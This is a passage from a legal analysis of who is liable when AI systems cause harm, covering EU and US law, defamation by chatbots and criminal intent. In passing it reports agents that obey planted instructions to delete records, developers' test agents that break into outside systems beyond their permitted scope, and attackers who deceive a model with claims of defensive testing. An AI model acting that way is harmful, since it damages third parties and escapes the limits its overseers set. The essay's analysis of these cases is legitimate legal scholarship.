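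The rule on attackers is simpler than in most American states. Under Article 13, a third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce the maker's liability to the victim, and the recitals give the example of someone exploiting a security weakness. If the weakness makes an agent defective, its maker owes the victim full compensation even when the attacker is far more to blame. A court can still reduce the award if the victim was at fault.

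Yet the company in the deleted-records case would receive nothing under the directive, which compensates only natural persons and excludes data used for professional purposes. A private customer who lost family photographs in the same attack could claim compensation.

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put these rules into national law. A directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. In a country that misses the deadline, a victim would therefore depend on judges interpreting the existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. Countries generally cannot make the rules stricter or weaker, but Article 18 lets them remove the state-of-knowledge defence under certain conditions. Finland and Luxembourg did not allow that defence under the old directive. Anyone judging a case therefore also has to check the national statute.

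### What the EU gave up

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people bring fault-based claims. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's proven fault caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

The withdrawal matters most to victims the product rules don't cover. The company with the deleted records might have used the presumption against the developer or supplier. Someone with a claim against a business that carelessly used an AI system, but didn't make or supply it, might have used the presumption against that business. Both now depend on each country's fault rules.

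Some critics wanted the proposal to go further. Noto La Diega and Bezerra (2024), in *Can there be responsible AI without AI liability?*, argued that its focus on fault was inadequate, and that making claims easier to prove was not enough when large language models behave unpredictably and people rely on autonomous agents for complex tasks. They also objected that it took its risk categories from the EU's AI Act, although liability arises only after a risk has turned into harm. They wanted the EU to move towards strict liability. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, also recommended strict liability for general-purpose systems.

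Their criticism is sound for random failures. If a well-tested agent does something destructive once in a million uses, the victim may be unable to show any fault, and a presumption that fault caused the harm is then useless. The criticism is weaker in the deleted-records case, where the rerun figures are evidence of carelessness, so even an inadequate directive would have been better for that company than none.

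*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) links the renewed calls for EU liability rules to recent incidents involving AI agents, some of which happened during testing. Product liability may not cover the incidents during testing, because a model still being tested may not yet have been placed on the market or put into service.

### Bills in the US Congress

Two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives are drafting the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act (SAFE AI Act). *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, describes the bill as a federal minimum that states could exceed. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the discussion draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their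 models take against third parties. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

A rule about unintended actions would prevent a developer from using unpredictability as an excuse, because it covers actions that nobody wanted. It would fit the attack on Hugging Face, a third party that had no part in OpenAI's tests. The company with the deleted records is less clearly covered, because it was using the agent itself. The people whose records the agent deleted would have a better claim to be third parties. The final wording would also have to specify whether an action is "unintended" when an attacker wanted it and the developer did not.

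Other proposals stay closer to existing product law. The AI LEAD Act defines an AI system as a product, which would settle whether AI systems count as products, the question Character.AI contested in Garcia. According to a summary published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, the Act would let the federal government, states and private parties sue developers over defective design or a failure to warn. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes another bill, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

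### Innovation, open models and users' choices

In his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Eric Goldman raises the possibility that plaintiffs' lawyers will "overrun and extinguish the AI industry", but he also suggests that early wins like Garcia's may be giving them false hope. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, however, the AI LEAD Act would simply encourage safe design without stopping companies from innovating. The summary dismisses the risk to innovation too quickly, given Ramakrishnan's concern that stricter liability may lead developers to withhold useful capabilities.

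The worry is a stronger objection to some rules than to others. A court that weighs risks against benefits already considers what users gain from a model. It would not do so under a rule that imposed liability for every unintended action, or under a template bill for US states from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm without proof of negligence or defect. The argument for such a rule is that catastrophes may be too large and too hard to investigate for ordinary claims to work.

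Open-weight developers, who let anyone download their models' weights, have a separate complaint. Slater (2026) argues in *Supporting Openness & Safety* that many proposals assume one company develops a product, distributes it and can control what happens afterwards, which is often not true of open development.

The EU directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. This protects a hobbyist, but a large company that releases a model to attract business might not qualify. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) treats the developer as the manufacturer unless a third party "substantially and unforeseeably alters" the model. That exception may almost never apply, because people routinely train the refusals out of downloaded models and a court could call nearly any such change foreseeable. It seems fairer to ask whether the developer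 could have made the model reasonably safe at release, knowing that some people would alter it. Someone who made an unusually dangerous change would then be mainly responsible for that change.

The remaining objection is that users make their own decisions. OpenAI has argued in the Raine case that the boy misused ChatGPT. Misuse is not always a defence in product law, because makers have to allow for foreseeable misuse, and a suicidal teenager confiding in a chatbot is now easy to foresee. The objection is more convincing when the user is a professional. PYMNTS reports that Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would keep doctors, lawyers and financial advisers responsible for checking the AI tools they use, while requiring developers to publish their models' specifications.

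A lawyer who cites invented cases in a filing without looking them up should not be able to pass the whole loss to the developer. But the lawyer's client did not choose the tool, and even professionals need the right information to choose sensibly. For a business deciding whether to let an agent delete its records, knowing how often the agent obeys planted instructions would be more useful than a general description of the model.

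## Applying the "neutral tools" rules of online publishing, copyright and defamation

Calling a model a neutral tool does not by itself defeat a negligence or product liability claim, but in American online publishing law "neutral tools" is part of a legal test. A website that passes the test can get a claim dismissed without showing that it took any care. Copyright law has a similar rule for devices with lawful uses. Defamation law, which deals with false statements that damage someone's reputation, has no such rule. OpenAI won a defamation case partly by showing that its user knew ChatGPT was unreliable.

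### The test in *Roommates.com*

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) stops American courts from treating a website as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. If a user defames a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the user but not Meta, which owns Facebook. The immunity does not cover information that the site helped to create or develop.

The Ninth Circuit explained what counts as developing information in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). According to the digital rights group EFF, the site made users choose from set answers about the sex, sexual orientation and family status of the roommate they wanted, allegedly in breach of housing discrimination law. Requiring those answers made the site something like a co-developer of them, so it lost its immunity. A site that offered "neutral tools", such as an open comment box,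 could keep its immunity even if some users typed in illegal preferences.

The test is whether the site contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful. The court gave the example of an editor who does so by removing "not" from a message saying that someone did not steal an artwork. Correcting the spelling in a libellous message would not count, because the message was already libellous.

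The legal test is narrower than the philosophical question of whether a technology can be neutral. A site can promote some posts much more than others and still pass. A site that fails the test isn't necessarily liable. Roommates.com eventually won its case in 2012, when the Ninth Circuit decided that the housing laws did not cover the choice of a roommate.

### Three kinds of output

A court applying the test to generative AI must identify what makes the output unlawful, find out who supplied that part, and decide whether anything the system added was material to the unlawfulness.

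When a chatbot invents a politician's criminal conviction, the false claim is the unlawful part. Neither the user nor any website supplied it, so the company is not merely passing on another provider's information. Reason reports that Chris Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, agrees that a company cannot claim immunity for content it helped to create.

Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* argues that a company should not be able to defend a chatbot's false claim as a "remix" of what other people wrote in its training data if that claim had never existed anywhere before. It cites law professor Eugene Volokh, who points out that all human speech rearranges words the speaker already knows. On the remix theory, a newspaper would hardly be the author of its own articles. Some companies may doubt the defence too. According to a commentator quoted by Fortune (2025), Character.AI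 had not claimed Section 230 immunity when sued over its chatbots.

If a search result quotes a website word for word, the service should keep its immunity even though its software chose the passage, because the website's author supplied the unlawful part. Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023) suggested that developers could preserve a plausible claim to immunity by designing models to piece together quotations from other people's text. The claim becomes much weaker if the system rewrites the passages or merges facts about two people with the same name.

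An image made on request is the hardest of the three cases, because the user and the model both contribute to it. When someone asked Grok to undress a photograph, the user supplied the photograph and the idea, and the model supplied the naked body. The model's contribution seems material, because the photograph was lawful and the request alone showed nobody naked, though X could argue that the user's idea made the image unlawful. By contrast, a program that only brightened a nude photograph would probably count as a neutral tool.

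Stanford HAI also warned that the law might reward a hands-off approach to safety, because the more a developer shapes a model's speech, the less likely the developer is to keep its immunity. This concern matters less if Section 230 doesn't cover a chatbot's own sentences, because even a developer that did no safety training would then have no immunity to protect.

### Two rulings about scam ads

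In March 2026, Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in California, ruled on the same day in two cases about Facebook ads that promoted Chinese penny stocks. In one of them, he applied the "neutral tools" test to generative AI. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) compares the two rulings.

In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the scam ads. The judge dismissed the case because the scammers alone had chosen to lie, and Meta's tools for spreading content were neutral. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's AI had also written parts of the ads. An advertiser who wanted to promise astronomical weekly returns could give that message to Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool, which would produce ads with its own added text and images. The judge accepted that the tool needed "inspiration from the scammers"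 but held that the added language "is still the creation of Meta". Section 230 therefore did not block the claim at that stage.

Meta also argued that software, not a person, had reviewed the ads. The judge replied that Meta had chosen to use the software and could not use that choice to plead ignorance. Goldman objects that the judge did not properly consider when a machine "knows" something. The objection is fair for claims that depend on Meta's knowledge, such as aiding a fraud, but it does not affect the ruling on who created the ads.

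The *Bouck* plaintiffs got past Section 230 by arguing that Meta's own false statements had led them to buy shares, but they still lost. In June, Judge Seeborg held that this argument made their case one of securities fraud, which a federal statute barred them from bringing under state law. Another judge dismissed two similar cases in July for the same reason.

*Bouck* is therefore a weak precedent, from one trial judge who had to assume that the allegations were true. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, of the law firm Katten, call its reasoning unprecedented because no court in the Ninth Circuit had previously let a claim proceed on the theory that a platform created an unlawful ad through its AI tool. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) reports that courts more widely have been reluctant to apply Section 230 immunity to generative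 AI when ruling on early motions to dismiss.

### How regulators answered X

X compared Grok's users to people who upload illegal content. This fits the basic case under Section 230, in which users provide content and the site only carries it. But Grok's own account publicly posted many of the images in reply to users.

Users remained open to prosecution, but regulators also investigated the company. In January 2026, the British regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation into whether X had met its duties under the Online Safety Act, and the European Commission opened one under the EU's Digital Services Act. California's attorney general began investigating xAI, which develops Grok, and ordered it to stop producing such images. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. None of these steps was a finding of liability, and regulators outside the United States did not have to consider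 Section 230.

X first restricted image generation to paying subscribers and then announced that it had stopped Grok from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing. X could therefore change how Grok handled such requests, which is hard to reconcile with placing all the responsibility on users. The changes show that a precaution was available, though they don't prove that X was careless earlier.

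The writer Ashley St. Clair sued xAI in New York that month over sexualised images of her, alleging among other things that Grok's design was unreasonably dangerous. xAI countersued, arguing that its terms of service required her to bring the case in Texas. Such terms can bind a victim who has an account, but many people in altered photographs have never agreed to them.

### Recorders, file sharing and internet access

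Section 230 does not limit intellectual property law, so copyright has its own rules about tools. The US Supreme Court came close to accepting the hammer argument in *Sony v. Universal* (1984), a case about the Betamax video recorder. Customers could use the recorder to copy television programmes illegally, but they could also use it to record programmes to watch later, which was lawful. The court held that selling a device "capable of substantial noninfringing uses" did not make Sony liable for what customers copied.

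In *Grokster* (2005), two companies distributed file-sharing software that also had lawful uses. They lost because they had promoted it as a tool for infringement, including to users of earlier services known for piracy. The cases came out differently because the sellers behaved differently, not because one technology was more neutral than the other.

The US Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) narrowed this kind of liability further. Cox sold internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a company working for the record labels sent it 163,148 notices that subscribers' connections were being used to share music illegally. Cox cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement in that period, and a jury awarded the labels $1 billion. The Supreme Court reversed the judgment against Cox. It held that a provider is liable for contributing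 to a user's infringement only if it intended its service to be used that way, and that knowing about infringement and doing too little to stop it does not prove intent. The copyright owner must show that the provider either encouraged infringement or tailored the service to it.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the rule too narrow. She pointed out that a provider could now sell a connection, without risking liability, to someone who says a more scrupulous company cut him off for piracy. She would have kept open a claim for aiding and abetting, under which a court can sometimes infer intent from knowledge that a particular harm is practically certain. Ochoa's *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* observes that the majority also seems to have rejected the older test of knowledge plus a material contribution.

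Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability* notes that the *Cox* decision may affect generative AI services. The most important effect may be on how courts treat a developer's knowledge of how often infringement occurs. If a developer knows that one conversation in 1,000 ends with a user making an infringing copy, that is good evidence of foreseeability in a negligence case, but under *Cox* that knowledge alone would not make the developer liable for the user's infringement. A general-purpose chatbot has substantial lawful uses, so the developer would be at risk mainly if it had encouraged the copying, for example by advertising a video generator as a way to make new episodes of a famous cartoon.

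### A model that copies without being asked

*Cox* concerns a company that helps somebody else to infringe. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a poem about autumn, and it reproduces a copyrighted one. The user did not set out to infringe, so the company may not have helped anybody to infringe. A court would then have to ask whether the company made the copy itself.

This is called direct infringement, and it does not require intent or even carelessness, so the company could not defend itself by showing that nobody could have predicted the copying. However, American courts usually require that the defendant did something to cause the particular copy. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), a federal appeals court held that a cable company's customers, not the company, made the copies when they chose a programme and pressed "record" on a remote video recorder. The AI company has a weaker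 argument that its user made the copy, because someone who asks for any poem about autumn has not chosen the one that appears.

In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court I found OpenAI liable in a case brought by GEMA, which manages music rights, because ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of well-known German songs. The prompts were simple, and the court held OpenAI, rather than the users, responsible for the output.

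Who runs the model also matters. A developer that releases a model's files and never sees them again resembles the seller of a video recorder. A company that runs its own chatbot can filter the answers, whereas Cox could not directly control what its subscribers did online. American copyright law has a separate rule, vicarious liability, for companies that profit directly from infringement they have the right and ability to supervise. The Supreme Court did not consider that rule in *Cox*, and the rule may suit chatbot companies better than internet providers.

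### *Walters v. OpenAI*

In 2023, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. After several failed attempts, it produced an invented claim that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling from the foundation. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia, and in May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company without a trial. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) describes the ruling as resting on three independent grounds.

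First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, explains that Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up and had seen repeated warnings about it. He also knew that the lawsuit was newer than the information available to the model. He established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

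Second, Walters could not show fault. He argued that it was negligent to release a model that OpenAI knew would invent facts. The judge replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every error no matter how careful it had been, which is strict liability. Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done instead. As a public figure, he also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was. OpenAI's expert testified that the company's efforts to reduce errors led the industry, and Walters did not rebut this.

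Third, Walters had admitted that he suffered no actual damage.

The ruling on fault is sound and matches the general law of negligence. A better-prepared claimant might propose that the chatbot search for a source before accusing a named person of a crime, and show by rerunning the chatbot how many false accusations this would prevent. The first ground depends more on Riehl being an unusually well-informed reader.

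AEI (2025) defends the result as good policy because it encourages companies both to warn users and to reduce errors. But if the warning were enough by itself, companies would have little legal reason to reduce errors, which is more expensive. Goldman notes that suits like this one would then be pointless.

AEI adds that a victim would have a better chance of winning a suit against a newspaper that printed the falsehood. But people who aren't professionals also repeat AI answers. In *Whodunit?*, Pearson imagines an elderly blogger who unknowingly posts a defamatory AI answer and gets sued when it spreads. Pearson wants to protect such users unless they acted intentionally or recklessly. But if the developer also escapes liability by having taken reasonable care, the victim may have nobody to sue.

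### Later American cases

Google tried to use *Walters* against Robby Starbuck, an activist who alleges that its AI tools generated false statements about him, including that he had committed sexual assault, stalked someone and shot a man in the leg. Judge Adams refused to dismiss the case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), in July 2026. The *Walters* court ruled on evidence about what one reader knew and saw, but Starbuck had only filed his complaint, so the judge could not yet tell what Google's disclaimers said or who had read them. Delaware law also does not require proof that a reader believed the statement.

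Starbuck also alleges that he warned Google, first by complaining publicly about its earlier chatbot, Bard, in 2023 and 2024, and then in letters that reached its legal department on July 31 and August 12, 2025. The 22 statements he is suing over date from August 14 onwards. Unlike Walters, who had no comparable evidence, Starbuck could support a finding of actual malice if he proves that the people responsible for the system knew about the falsehoods and did nothing.

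Unpredictable output complicates such warnings. The alleged statements changed from day to day, so a letter about an invented assault might not alert Google to an invented shooting. Google could answer that it cannot correct a sentence its model has not yet written. But it might be able to block unsupported criminal accusations against someone who has already complained, at the risk of suppressing some true ones. Adams did not require Starbuck to explain at this stage how Google could have fixed the problem.

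The complaint relies partly on statements Google's AI allegedly generated, including that it had given false information about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users and had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people like him. Google objected that Starbuck could not accuse the AI of routinely making things up and then ask the court to believe it. The statements are probably weak evidence, since a chatbot can invent a precise number of users as easily as it can invent a conviction. Adams let the allegations stand only because a Delaware complaint survives if success is possible, even if it is not probable.

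Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, may have a stronger claim for losses because its customers, unlike Riehl, apparently believed a false statement and acted on it. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that customers cancelled contracts after reading on Google that the state had sued the company over its sales practices, though the government had never sued it. According to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*, the company alleges that Google's AI Overview, a summary shown above search results, made up the lawsuit and cited sources that did not support it. Wolf River is seeking more than $100 million, and in January 2026 a federal court sent the case back to the state courts.

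### Courts in Germany and China

German courts have been less willing to treat a chatbot's statements as a third party's. In September 2025, the Hamburg Regional Court issued an interim order against xAI after Grok falsely wrote on X that taxpayers funded Campact, a campaign group. The court attributed the statement to xAI because Grok's account had published it as its own.

The Munich court that ruled on the song lyrics also ruled on Google's AI Overviews in May 2026. In LG München I (2026), two publishing companies complained that the overviews connected them with scams and subscription traps. The overviews cited a law firm's article, but the publishers said the article was about other businesses. Google argued that it only displayed third parties' information automatically and should be liable, if at all, only after someone notified it of an obvious violation. The court held that the overviews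 were Google's own content and that the EU's protections for hosts and search engines did not apply.

PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* summarises the reasons: the overviews use their own words, they contain claims that appear in none of the sources, and treating them as search results would leave victims without a remedy. The last reason is persuasive when the cited article is accurate but about a different company, because its author has done nothing wrong. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual.

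Google also argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. DW reports that the court rejected this because the overview was a self-contained statement and gave readers no sign that it might be unreliable. Google pointed out that the text had since changed through machine learning, but the court still ordered the company not to repeat most of the disputed claims, with fines of up to €250,000 per violation. Security Management's *Court Holds Google Liable for Incorrect AI Answers* reports that Google plans to appeal.

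The contrast with *Walters* is smaller than it looks, because the claimants sought different remedies. The German publishers wanted the court to stop the statements, and German law does not require fault for such an order. Walters sued for money and had to prove fault. A court could reasonably find a developer blameless for the first false answer and still require it to prevent the next one.

The Hangzhou Internet Court in China did require fault for liability, in a ruling publicised in January 2026. A user had asked a chatbot about a university's campuses and received a wrong answer. When the user objected, the chatbot promised 100,000 yuan in compensation if its answer was wrong and suggested suing in that court. The user sued there and lost. The court held that the chatbot was not a legal person and that its promise did not bind the company. It also treated the chatbot as a service rather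 than a product, so strict liability did not apply. It found that the developer had warned users and taken reasonable steps to improve accuracy, and that the user had not shown that the error caused any loss.

Air Canada's chatbot had also made a promise, but it concerned the airline's own refunds, so the customer had a much better reason to rely on it. The Hangzhou case also gives no guidance on defamation, because the plaintiff was the user who had seen the warnings, not someone the chatbot had made false statements about.

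### Pleading unreliability and advertising reliability

Gibson Dunn, which represented OpenAI in *Walters*, says it showed that the company leads the industry in reducing hallucinations and also works hard to warn users that they can still happen. Both claims can be true, just as a carmaker can truthfully advertise good brakes and also warn drivers that they work less well on ice.

A company contradicts itself when it tells customers that they can rely on its answers and then tells a court that no reasonable person would. American law generally doesn't forbid this, because the rule against taking contradictory positions applies mainly to positions that a party has already used successfully in court. But the advertising is evidence of what an ordinary reader would believe. OpenAI promoted GPT-5 as a team of experts with PhDs two years after Riehl's conversation, too late to affect him, but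 the promotion could have affected someone who read a false accusation in ChatGPT last month.

Where a company puts the warning matters too. A line in the terms of service does little to change how people read a confidently worded summary at the top of a search page. If the company instead noted beside a particular accusation that its system had found no source for it, readers would find the warning much harder to ignore. The note would also raise the question of why the company displayed the accusation at all.

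## Deciding criminal guilt and moral blame when nobody intended the harm

A civil court can make a company pay for a harm nobody intended, but a criminal court can punish such a harm much less often, because most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind as well as a harmful act. Many American criminal codes distinguish four such states. People act with purpose if they want the result, with knowledge if they are practically certain of it, recklessly if they consciously take an unjustified risk of it, and negligently if they miss a risk they should have noticed. Criminal negligence usually requires a gross failure, worse than the ordinary carelessness that is enough for civil damages. The law doesn't treat a model as a person, so prosecutors have to find the required state of mind in a human being, or in a company through the people who work for it.

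### Acting through an instrument

The law treats someone who uses an unwitting person to commit a crime much like someone who uses a gun. In the English case *R v Michael* (1840), Catherine Michael wanted to kill her baby. She gave the baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum, which contains opium, and said it was medicine. The nurse thought the baby didn't need it and left it on the mantelpiece. The nurse's five-year-old son later took the bottle and gave the baby a fatal dose. Michael was guilty of murder, although she had not planned for the boy to give the drug. Lawyers call the nurse and her son innocent agents because they lacked the state of mind required for guilt.

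The same reasoning applies to an attacker who gets a model to do harm. The operators of the espionage campaign told Claude they were doing defensive testing, much as Michael told the nurse that the poison was medicine. In the deleted-records case, the attacker who planted the instructions is as guilty as if they had typed the delete command. A court might prefer to call the model an instrument, since the innocent-agent rule usually refers to a person, but the result would be the same.

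The agent's randomness does not excuse this attacker. Even if the agent follows the planted text in only 30% of runs, the attacker intended a deletion every time, and the failed runs are probably attempted crimes.

For deliberate attacks, then, the neutral-tool claim gets the user's guilt right, though other people can be guilty of the same crime.

### When an agent does more than it was told

The thief whose agent deletes a database as well as copying it is in much the same position as the defendant in an Irish case, *R v Faulkner* (1877). A sailor went to steal rum from a ship's hold and lit a match to see by. The rum caught fire and the ship burned. The court quashed his conviction for arson because the judge had told the jury that an intention to steal was enough. A conviction required the state of mind for arson itself, which could have been recklessness about fire.

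On this principle, the thief's guilt for the deletion depends on what the thief knew about agents. Someone who has seen the same agent wipe files on earlier jobs and uses it again is reckless, but a first-time user may not be. Legislatures can relax this requirement. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American statute against hacking, a person who deliberately breaks into a computer can be guilty of causing damage and loss even if they did not expect any. That seems fair, because the intruder had no right to access the computer.

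Vague instructions are harder to deal with. In *People v. Luparello* (1986), a California man told his friends to get a former lover's whereabouts from an acquaintance of hers "at any cost". They killed the acquaintance. An appeals court upheld Luparello's murder conviction because the killing was a natural and probable consequence of the crime he had asked for. This rule might seem to suit AI agents too, since an agent told to obtain a document "whatever it takes" might do things its user never considered. In 2010 the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy proposed applying it to programmers and users who should have foreseen an AI's offence.

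The natural and probable consequences rule was made for helpers who are themselves criminals, and it can convict someone of a serious intentional crime for what amounts to negligence. California abolished it for murder in 2018. The UK Supreme Court abandoned a similar rule in *R v Jogee* (2016), holding that foreseeing a further crime is only evidence of an intention to help with it. It would be strange to apply the rule to AI when courts and legislatures are moving away from it for people. A recklessness charge would cover the worst cases, as long as prosecutors could show that the user knew what the agent might do.

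### When a developer's agents break in

Nobody at OpenAI told its agents to attack Hugging Face, and nobody at Anthropic told Claude to enter a real company's database. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes a person who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorization. Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in 1986, and the Senate committee said it wanted to exclude mistaken, inadvertent and careless access.

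Unlike a shop whose chatbot goes wrong, staff at both companies intended their agents to break into something, but they had chosen targets they were allowed to attack. If a security firm sends an employee to break into a client's office as a test, and the employee enters the neighbour's office instead, the firm did not intend to burgle the neighbour.

OpenAI's agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. If a human employee had written this, it would have been excellent evidence of intent, and the company might have been guilty too, since American companies can be liable for crimes their employees commit on the job at least partly to benefit the company. But a model is not an employee, and no court appears to have treated a model's reasoning as its developer's intention. Anthropic called its models' conduct reckless, which usefully describes their behaviour but does not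 prove that anyone at Anthropic consciously ignored the risk.

If an engineer sees agents entering an outside system and lets them carry on, it becomes much easier to prove intent for the later intrusions. An engineer who suspects it and switches off the alerts may be wilfully blind. The US Supreme Court defined wilful blindness in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011) as believing that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoiding confirmation. California alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of earlier escapes. The distinction would matter greatly in a criminal court, because OpenAI could have ignored the signs only if someone there had noticed them.

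A developer who has measured a model's failure rate may be practically certain that some agent will break in somewhere over a million runs, which sounds like the legal definition of knowledge. Yet the builder of a long tunnel may be practically certain that a worker will die, and we don't call the builder a murderer. In *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012), the legal scholar Kenneth Simons argues that such knowledge is generally less culpable than knowing that an act will harm a particular person. If the two were treated alike, a company could turn a modest risk into a knowing crime just by gaining customers. Recklessness fits better because it lets a court consider whether the risk was justified and what precautions the developer took.

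### Supplying a service that criminals use

A developer can also be accused of helping a user commit a crime. The leading recent American decision on aiding and abetting, *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), is a civil case, but the law firm Paul, Weiss (2023) expected lawyers to cite it in criminal cases too because it explains the doctrine in general.

The terrorist group ISIS attacked a nightclub in Istanbul in 2017. Howe (2023) reports that the family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Twitter, Facebook and Google, arguing that the companies knew ISIS was using their platforms, did too little to remove it, and recommended its posts through their algorithms. The US Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the companies.

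In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the Court held that a helper is liable only if its assistance is so knowing and substantial that it culpably participates in the wrong. Goldman points out in *The Internet Survives SCOTUS Review (This Time)* that the Court accepted that Twitter knew it was playing "some sort of role" in ISIS's activities, but held that this was not enough. Weak evidence of either knowledge or assistance requires stronger evidence of the other. According to Justia's summary of the case, creating a media platform is no more culpable than creating email or mobile phones, and the companies had no duty to cut off customers who used the service for illicit ends.

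This is the closest criminal law comes to the neutral-tool claim, and the reasoning is sound for general services. A phone company knows that some of its customers are planning robberies. If that knowledge made it an accomplice, it would have to listen to everybody's calls.

The Court's reasoning about Twitter fits a chatbot less well. Lawfare notes that the Court described the platforms as "passive" and "agnostic" about content. Twitter's algorithm matched users with posts that other people had written, whereas a chatbot writes a new answer to each question, and its developer has trained it to treat some questions differently from others. That makes the assistance more active but not more knowing, because the company's staff usually don't know that the conversation is taking place. The decision may also apply less widely than it seems to. The law firm Akerman quotes Justice Jackson's separate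 opinion, which called it "narrow in important respects", and Transnational Litigation Blog's *Are Social Media Algorithms “Passive Nonfeasance”?* criticises the Court for treating even recommendation algorithms as passive.

### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

On April 21, 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over the shooting at Florida State University a year earlier. The gunman killed two people and wounded six, according to *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI* (Schneider, 2026). Phoenix Ikner is charged with murder and attempted murder.

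Uthmeier said that ChatGPT had told the gunman what type of gun and ammunition to use, and what time of day and where on campus he would find more people, according to FOX 13's *Florida launches criminal investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*. OpenAI answered that ChatGPT had given factual information available across the internet and had not encouraged any harm. It also called ChatGPT "a general-purpose tool", according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Florida launches criminal investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*.

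Under Florida law, anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime can be as guilty as the person who commits it. Uthmeier said in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) that if ChatGPT were a person, "it would be facing charges for murder". That is not certain, because Florida's standard jury instruction, quoted in Justia's *Orinthid Jabbar Hayes v. State of Florida*, requires the helper to have had "a conscious intent that the criminal act be done". A shop assistant who answered questions about ammunition on Monday and about busy times on campus on Tuesday would not have had that intent unless they realised what the questions were for. If the customer had explained the plan and the assistant kept answering, a jury could well infer intent.

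Even if the imaginary person would be guilty, that would not make OpenAI guilty. Ramsden and Loring (2026) argue in *Florida Weighs Criminal Liability for Developers* that the inquiry has to turn to whether the people behind the system intended it to assist wrongdoing, knew that criminal use was likely, or consciously ignored clear risks. Only the first clearly satisfies the jury instruction on helping. The other two better fit a charge such as manslaughter by culpable negligence, which in Florida requires far more than ordinary carelessness. Legal experts interviewed for Prothom Alo's *Can ChatGPT be charged in a murder?* likewise thought negligence or recklessness the most plausible charges. One, Matthew Tokson of the University of Utah, said that a case without internal documents recognising the risk would be difficult.

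Prosecutors seem to be looking for such documents. They subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials from March 2024 to April 2026 on users' threats to harm themselves or others, and on reporting crimes to the police. Uthmeier also said he would examine what people at the company "should have known", but that is a negligence standard and would not make anyone an accomplice to murder.

OpenAI's description of ChatGPT as a general-purpose tool supports the claim that the company did not intend the harm, since a product with hundreds of millions of users was plainly not made for shootings. The information was also publicly available, which matters for causation because the gunman might have found it elsewhere. Neither point shows whether anyone at OpenAI knew that ChatGPT kept helping people who seemed to be planning violence. Rerunning the conversation could show how often the model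 would have answered, and therefore what OpenAI could have learned by testing, but not what anyone there had actually learned.

Demanding more vigilance also has a drawback. Eugene Volokh, who thinks prosecutors would have a difficult case, asked in an interview with Central Florida Public Media (2026) how far we want AI tools to monitor their users and guess who might be planning a crime.

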